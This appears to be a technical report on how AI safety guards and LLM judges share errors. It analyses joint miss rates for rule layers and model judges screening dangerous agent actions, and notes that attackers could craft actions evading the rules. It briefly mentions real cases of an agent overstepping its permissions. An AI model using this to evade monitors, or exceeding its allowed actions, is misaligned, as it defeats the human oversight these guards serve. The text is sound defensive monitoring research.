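A model from the same family may still be the best checker available. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three sets of questions. A developer with the strongest model might have to accept a weaker guard to get one from another family.

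Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. So a model can catch errors in work it couldn't reliably do itself. Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge choosing between two answers to a student taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who can answer a question unaided should also be able to pick the right option, and one who can't may still recognize it.

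This advantage is smaller for many guards. A guard usually sees one output and has to notice the fault without a correct alternative to compare it with. Checking an output also doesn't always take much less work than producing it, as Zhao and colleagues showed with their arithmetic task.

The advantage also depends on the condition. An agent fixing a bug may have to search thousands of lines of code, while the guard only has to decide whether the user authorised one command. But when the hard part is deciding what the instruction "clean up the PR" permits, the guard faces the same question as the agent, and having less work to do doesn't make the answer clearer.

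A weaker guard from another developer can therefore be the better choice. In the earlier example, the model missed 14% of the wrong answers in a test set but 50% of its own. A guard that missed 25% of both would look worse in testing but let through half as many of the model's own errors. It would lose that advantage if it tended to fail on the same questions as the model, as models from different developers often do.

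## Shared mistakes across more than 350 models

A guard from another developer avoids the guarded model's blind spots only if the two models tend to fail on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the mistakes of more than 350 models overlap.

The researchers used three sets of responses. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face set has 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the set from Stanford's HELM has 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

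### The same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average was 60%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

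The chance baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option attracted 70% of the wrong answers and the other two 15% each, two models choosing independently would pick the same wrong option in 53.5% of the cases where both were wrong (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Much of the 60% agreement could therefore come from well-designed wrong options. This explanation would not help a guard, which also has to reject plausible errors.

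For the résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. Two models of average accuracy from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. Here too, models with independent errors could have a correlation above zero, because any error in the human rating enters both differences. If the human ratings contained as much random error as each model's, the correlation between two such models would be 0.5.

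### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then estimated how the rate of shared wrong answers depends on what two models have in common. The first row below gives the rate for two models of average accuracy that share none of the listed features, and the other rows give how much each shared feature adds to that rate.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 39.8% | 60.2% |
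| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. By this estimate, replacing a guard from the guarded model's developer with an equally accurate one from another developer would reduce the rate by only two points. On Hugging Face, changing both developer and architecture would reduce it by 14 points. In the résumé task, more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

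### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Developers sometimes score a model by comparing its answers with those of another model, which acts as the judge. Kim and colleagues simulated this on HELM, using each developer's most accurate model as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the other model answers 60 correctly, and both are wrong on 15. Both are then right on 55. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of the 15, the judge marks 64 answers as correct, four too many. If they matched on only 5, as expected by chance, the judge would mark 60 as correct, because the 5 wrong answers it accepted would offset the 5 right answers it rejected.

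With the same numbers, a guard that solves each problem itself and compares the results is also wrong on 15 of the model's 40 wrong answers. It gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those 15, so it passes 9 of the 40, a miss rate of 22.5%. A more accurate guard might be wrong on only 8 of the 40 but match the model on 6 of them. Its rate of shared wrong answers would rise to 75%, but its miss rate would fall to 15%. Shared errors among accurate models therefore reduce the benefit of a better guard but don't necessarily eliminate it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it judges, using examples with known answers.

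### CAPA, a measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity over all questions instead of only those that both models get wrong. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions. This gives the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement of two independent models is

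c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × 1/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If k varies, the last factor is an average over the questions. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and negative for models that agree less often.

In the following example, two pairs of models answer 100 questions with four options each. The models are always certain, so a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies.

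| | Each model 80% accurate | Each model 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 40 |
| Only one right | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Expected agreement | 65.3% | 33.3% |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Both pairs agree on 76 questions, but for the accurate pair most of that agreement is unavoidable. Without the adjustment, models would seem more alike as they improved. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of questions.

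### Similar models and the trend with capability

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without options or an answer key. The researchers calculated CAPA from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. Adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

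Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If each model was as accurate without the options as with them, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but the judges may have believed the same wrong answers as the models they judged. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, unlike the replacement test in the previous section, which did so for models judging their own answers.

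They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity as measured by CAPA was higher among more accurate models. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, as most models in commercial use are.

### Whether difficult questions explain the pattern

CAPA adjusts for each model's overall accuracy but not for the difficulty of individual questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right, with independent errors on any given question. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so multiplying their overall error rates gives a 6.25% chance that both are wrong. They are actually both wrong on 10.25% of questions, because most of their errors are on the hard half.

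In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then checked whether models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues.

However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a set of hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when other developers' models were included. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the HELM data whether the models share errors beyond those explained by difficulty. In the Hugging Face data, some correlation remained beyond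 what difficulty explained, and it varied with the models' origins, not with the subject of the questions.

Measuring difficulty without using the models avoids this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it by how much people disagreed on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether the first sentence in each pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a summary's claims against its source. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when the pairs were divided more finely. However, the pairs people disagree on are not always the ones that are hard for models.

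Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The reason both models missed a violation matters to an operator mainly when choosing a remedy, since the violation gets through either way. If it was hard to detect, a more capable guard from any developer may catch it, but a guard with different training may be more useful if both models learned the same mistaken belief.

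### Current judges and errors in the labels

The models on the two leaderboards are old, but more recent judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with known preferences. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For five small open models that were right 66% of the time, the correlation was 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, hardly changed the correlations among the frontier judges. This is only weak evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the shared errors, since the cases that are hard for a small model may be easy for all the frontier ones.

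Wrong labels could also produce such a pattern, and may have done so when Jev and GPT-6 Astra checked the same claims. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges made independent errors on about another 3% of cases, each would appear to be 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this test for the less accurate open judges, and wrong labels make up a small share of those judges' apparent errors.

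On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the frontier judges' accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Labeling errors alone could explain these results only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The frontier models may instead share a safety standard that differs from the annotators'. If an operator's policy matched the annotators' standard, all three models would tend to misapply it in the same way.

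### Ten judges on three tasks

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied tasks that resemble a guard's work more closely. Judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. The statistical model describes their votes, given the true label y, as

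P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k)

where J_j is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, and the second sum covers each pair of judges once. The number h_j is judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and the coupling W_jk measures how closely the votes of judges j and k move together beyond those tendencies. If judge k votes yes, judge j's odds of voting yes are e^W times as high as they would otherwise be. Both h and W can differ between items whose true label is yes and those whose true label is no.

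The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 used ten judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues report these average couplings:

| Pair of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Anthropic | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Both from Meta | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Both from DeepSeek | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| From different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

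Coupling is stronger within a family than across families in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek on summarization, but the judges include only two DeepSeek models, so each DeepSeek figure comes from a single pair. On toxicity, if the averages are on the scale of the formula above, a yes from one Anthropic model multiplies another's odds of voting yes by about 1.55, compared with 1.34 for judges from different families. On relevance, the coupling between Anthropic models is almost the same as between judges from different families. The formula does not include item difficulty, so some of the coupling may come from items that are hard for every judge.

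A program can also use the couplings to combine votes better. Suppose two judges usually agree when the correct answer is no and disagree when it is yes. If both vote yes and a third votes no, the majority vote is yes, but the agreement between the first two can make no the more likely answer. Compared with a weighted majority vote, using such patterns raised accuracy from 82% to 91% on relevance, from 69% to 79% on toxicity and from 74% to 80% on summarization.

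Other studies disagree about how much a shared developer matters. For judges that checked labels on products in online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40, about the same as the 0.42 for frontier judges from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect of family when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, though their errors had correlations of about 0.65. Those questions had no answer options, so shared errors are not just a product of multiple-choice tests.

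### Guards tested on particular models' errors

None of these correlations measures how often a guard misses the guarded model's errors, because a guard that reads a finished answer may notice a mistake it would have made itself, or accept one it would have avoided.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly. They had open models from several families check their own and one another's solutions to nine kinds of problem, then calculated how much more often accepted solutions were correct than all solutions. This gain was smallest when models checked their own work, somewhat larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Across families, the gain was smaller when the two models tended to write similar solutions, because the checker then accepted more wrong ones.

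More accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. This counts against the idea that greater capability makes guards from other developers useless, although the largest model tested had only 72 billion parameters. The gain was also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

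In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models judge wrong answers about medical images. Each model judged the errors of all six without being told which model had made them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of another model's errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. This suggests that using a different model as the guard catches some errors the guarded model would accept, but the result does not show how much more it helps if that model comes from a different developer.

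How well a guard catches errors also depends on the capability of the model it guards. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as checkers of difficult mathematical proofs. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. Upgrading only the guarded model may therefore reduce violations but cause the guard to miss a larger share of those that remain.

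Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied a stronger and more recent guarded model, Claude Opus 4.6, by planting 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts it had written. Claude and GPT-5.4 then reviewed the material, and both found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found. Two separate sets of reviews by Claude overlapped by 52%, so changing the model reduced the overlap only modestly. Because the errors were planted, the comparison does not show which reviewer would catch more of Claude's own mistakes.

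A much weaker guard's errors could be more independent, but it would also make more of them. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07. At the error rates and correlations they report, two frontier judges from different developers would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 3.6% for a frontier judge and a small one. The small judge would also contradict the frontier judge in about a third of the cases that the frontier judge gets right. If either judge could block an output, the mixed pair would catch slightly more errors than the two frontier judges but raise far more false alarms.

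## One rule layer and four model judges on the same actions

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes on question sets, so an operator may want a second guard that isn't a language model. The obvious candidate is a rule layer, which uses ordinary code to check for fixed patterns. It can't judge meaning, but it may fail on different inputs from a model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one rule layer and four model judges on the same 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Pairs of judges missed far more actions in common than they would have if their errors were independent, while the rule layer and a judge shared only about as many misses as independence predicts.

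### The share that both guards miss

For two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of φ between their misses, the formula from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards gives a joint miss rate of

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula for the joint miss rate holds for any two guards that judge the same inputs. If each guard scores 1 for a violation it misses and 0 for one it catches, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both guards miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the two miss rates, p₁p₂, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is φ times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

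A low φ can be misleading when the guards' miss rates differ widely. If one guard misses 50% of violations and the other misses 5%, φ cannot exceed 0.23, even when the weaker guard catches none of the violations that the stronger one misses.

### Yang's actions and guards

Yang's collection contains 1,119 actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 "block" actions are used to count misses, and the 379 "allow" actions to count false alarms. The actions come from three sets. The first is a benchmark of 300 actions on which the developers tuned the rules. The same project team wrote the 630 actions in the second set, and added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The remaining 189 mostly concern cloud systems and software infrastructure, which the standard rules do not target. A language model helped construct this last set, which includes only actions whose labels an independent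 human annotator agreed with.

The rule layer is part of AgentTrust, a guard for AI agents that Yang also developed. It consists of 174 regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They received each action without its human-written description, because descriptions often named the threat. Every guard could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a human.

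Yang scored "review" in two ways. A lenient count treats it as a catch, and a strict count treats it as a miss because the guard did not stop the action. These are results from the lenient count:

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

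These numbers give a φ of 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus. Across all six pairs of judges, φ ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and every pair's misses were significantly related. For the rule layer paired with each judge, φ ranged from −0.04 to 0.04.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

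n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For two guards, the geometric mean is √(p₁p₂). If n independent guards each missed that share, they would together miss exactly the measured share. Haiku and Opus both miss 10.5%, so their geometric mean is also 10.5%, and

n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 2.961 / 2.250 = 1.32

The two judges therefore protect as well as 1.32 independent ones would. For the rule layer and Opus, the geometric mean is 11.9%, and n is 4.382 / 2.130 = 2.06.

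Small differences in n matter because the scale is logarithmic. If the guards' miss rates have a geometric mean of 10%, the guards together miss 5% of violations when n is 1.3, 4% when n is 1.4, and 1% when n is 2.

The lowest possible value is 1 only if the guards have equal miss rates. If the guards that miss 50% and 5% overlap completely, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.158, or 1.62, although the weaker guard contributes nothing. For this reason, Yang reports the lowest possible value beside each result. The next table uses the strict count:

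| Guards | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible value | Actions that all of them missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22–1.32 | 1.05–1.15 | 35–53 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.34–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

By this count, the rule layer paired with any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. By the lenient count, the four judges together missed five actions, and three of the four pairs of rule layer and judge missed more.

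### What an extra guard adds

A guard's miss rate when tested alone is a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added guard caught. Summed over the groups, so that one action can count more than once, the results under the strict count were:

| Added guard | Its miss rate alone | Extra catches |
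|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three of the four judges had missed. On the cloud set, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. An operator who tested only the rule layer would have seen a clear improvement, even though the stack as a whole had not improved. This result covers only one set of additional rules, and others might do better.

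Adding a guard also adds false alarms if any one guard can block an action. By the lenient count, Haiku flagged 18 of the 379 acceptable actions, Opus 16 and Sonnet 4. In the two sets for which Yang reports the overlap, the rule layer flagged 17 of 246 acceptable actions, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those 17. Guards that fail on different inputs let fewer violations through together, but their false alarms also fall on different actions, so nearly every false alarm adds to the total.

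### Judges from different developers

Pairing judges from different developers helped only a little. By the strict count, pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge averaged 1.37 equivalent layers, compared with 1.28 for two Claude judges. If each judge missed 10% of violations, both judges would miss about 5.2% in an all-Claude pair and about 4.3% in a mixed pair, compared with 1% if the two judges were independent.

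Even this gain may not come from using a judge from a different developer. GPT-5.5's verdicts come from an earlier collection that used larger batches and did not record the exact model version. Yang later ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on two of the three sets with complete records. By the strict count, it scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges, about the same as two Claude judges together. Paired with the rule layer, it scored 1.83.

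### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers hoped for independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently.

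That assumption failed in an experiment that Knight and Leveson (1986) describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

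The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs used limited precision and gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This error caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

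About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common misconceptions. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

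Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test, and on a million inputs they produced 429 cases of joint failure, compared with 115 expected. Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity in the specification that explained their programs' shared faults, but Ron and colleagues traced many of theirs to hard or ambiguous parts of it. A vague postcondition could likewise cause guards to fail together, since each guard has to interpret the same words.

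Redundancy still helped in both experiments. When three of the agents' programs voted, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of the students' programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

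*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. Mixing models helped more with writing programs than with Yang's judges, but did not make failures independent.

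### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call θ(x) the input's difficulty. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the failure rate of a randomly chosen program.

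Now choose two programs at random and independently. On any given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent failures would give only the squared mean. The variance is positive whenever some inputs that occur in use are harder than others, so programs then fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicated.

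The same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose only two dangerous actions ever occur, and judges vary in whether they recognise them:

| | Easy action | Hard action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | 80% | 20% | – |
| One judge misses it | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Two judges both miss it | 0% | 25% | 5% |

As with the easy and hard questions in the previous section, the errors overlap more than independence predicts, here 5% instead of 1%.

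These invented numbers are close to the measured results for Haiku and Opus. Each missed 10.5%, and 5.2% were missed by both. The example therefore shows that differences in difficulty could explain the whole overlap between the two judges, without any effect from shared training data or a common developer, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Checkers that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the programs to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For methods A and B, the joint failure rate becomes

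mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common:

| | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A fails | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Method B fails | 18% | 2% | 10% |
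| Two programs made with A both fail | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One made with A and one with B both fail | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the programs failed independently, both programs in a pair would fail together 1% of the time. The mixed pair fails together less often than that, and two programs made with the same method do so more often, although every program has the same failure rate.

There is some evidence that two different kinds of checker can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data on students who looked for planted faults in two railway signalling programs, either by reading the code or by running tests. In one program, the readers missed 44.0% of the faults and the testers 49.3%. If the two methods were independent,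 a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. Multiplying the miss rates for each fault and then averaging gives 17.9%, and the same calculation for two readers gives 25.3%. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

In the other program, a reader and a tester would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent. Each program had only eight faults, so the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

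A rule layer and a judge also work differently. A rule matches a known dangerous command however harmless the surrounding text looks, but it misses a new command with the same effect. A judge can recognise the effect but may allow the command when given a plausible reason for it. This could explain why so few actions got past both in Yang's study, though the study does not test this directly.

### How much difficulty explains

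To estimate how much of the overlap between judges comes from difficulty, Yang measured each action's difficulty by the share of other guards that missed it. When this measure included only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess joint misses by the lenient count and 61.8% by the strict one. Adding the rule layer lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges.

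A better measure of difficulty might explain more of the unexplained part, so that part is not evidence of a shared weakness. Yang tested one possible shared weakness, whether judges fail together on encoded or indirect commands. Both judges in a pair missed these less often than other commands, but the test included at most three joint misses for any pair.

The study also does not establish that the rule layer and the judges miss actions independently. Before collecting the new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set a standard based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge also misses it, divided by the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence. Each pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed if the 90% interval for its ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5,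 the interval ran from 0.31 to 10, so the data are consistent with both a tendency to miss different actions and a strong tendency to miss the same ones.

All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ below 0.30. But the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the test as evidence of independence.

### Unfamiliar actions

The rule layer's low overall miss rate comes largely from the first two sets, which the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the set on cloud systems. The first two sets supply 473 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the overall miss rate of 13.4% is a poor forecast for a new domain.

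A rule layer that misses 53% of violations lets through about half of the violations its paired judge misses, even if the two miss violations independently. The cloud set had too few joint misses to show whether pairs with a rule layer were more independent than pairs of judges.

Another team's collection of risky command-line code was harder for every guard. Out of 558 cases, the rule layer missed 431 by the strict count, and three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, and pairs of judges overlapped more. Much of the overlap between the rule layer and the judges seems to come from the difficulty of the cases. Changing the method helps less when the same cases are hard for nearly every guard.

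A single judge's miss rate can also change when its provider serves a different model. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5, and for 36 of these the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. In a later collection with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions and flagged 76 acceptable ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 and flagged 4. Part of that difference may come from how the judges received their tasks, because an older collection recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 6 false alarms. The overlap between guards was more stable than their individual error rates. With fixed versions and the strict count, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and pairs of one judge and the rule layer scored 1.88 to 2.18.

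### Whether sending an action to a human counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other guard. Whether these count as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better:

| | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the Claude judges | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
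| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Dangerous actions it adds to the three Claude judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Which count is right depends on what happens after the referral. If nobody reviews the action and the program runs it anyway, it is a miss. If a careful person always stops it, it is a catch. With a reviewer who stops a share r of the referred actions, GPT-5.5's miss rate is

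(8 + 47(1 − r)) / 560

because it allowed 8 dangerous actions outright or with only a warning. Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If the reviewers were no more careful than that, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 8.7%, close to the strict figure. An operator therefore has to measure the reviewers as well as the guard.

### Adversaries and the guarded model's own errors

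Nobody in the study tried to adapt an action to get past the guards. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and that a value near two equivalent layers doesn't show that the whole stack would withstand an attack.

The actions also came from people and from a model that wrote test cases, not from an agent making mistakes in use. The study therefore compares guards with one another but not with the model they are supposed to guard, whose own errors may be the ones that a similar judge misses most. To see what a rule layer could add there, return to the easy and hard actions above, and suppose that the guarded model resembles the judges and proposes a dangerous action only when it fails to recognise the danger. All its violations are then the hard action. Suppose also that a rule layer misses 10% of each action, regardless of what the models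 find hard:

| Guards | Missed on the test set | Missed among the guarded model's own violations |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 50% |
| Two judges | 5% | 25% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1% | 5% |

In this invented case, all three miss rates are five times as high on the model's own violations, and the rule layer is still the better second guard. A real rule layer might lose that advantage if its patterns didn't cover most of the model's errors. To find out, someone would have to run several guards on dangerous actions that an agent itself proposed. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping would suit this test, but the company published results on them only for its own guard.
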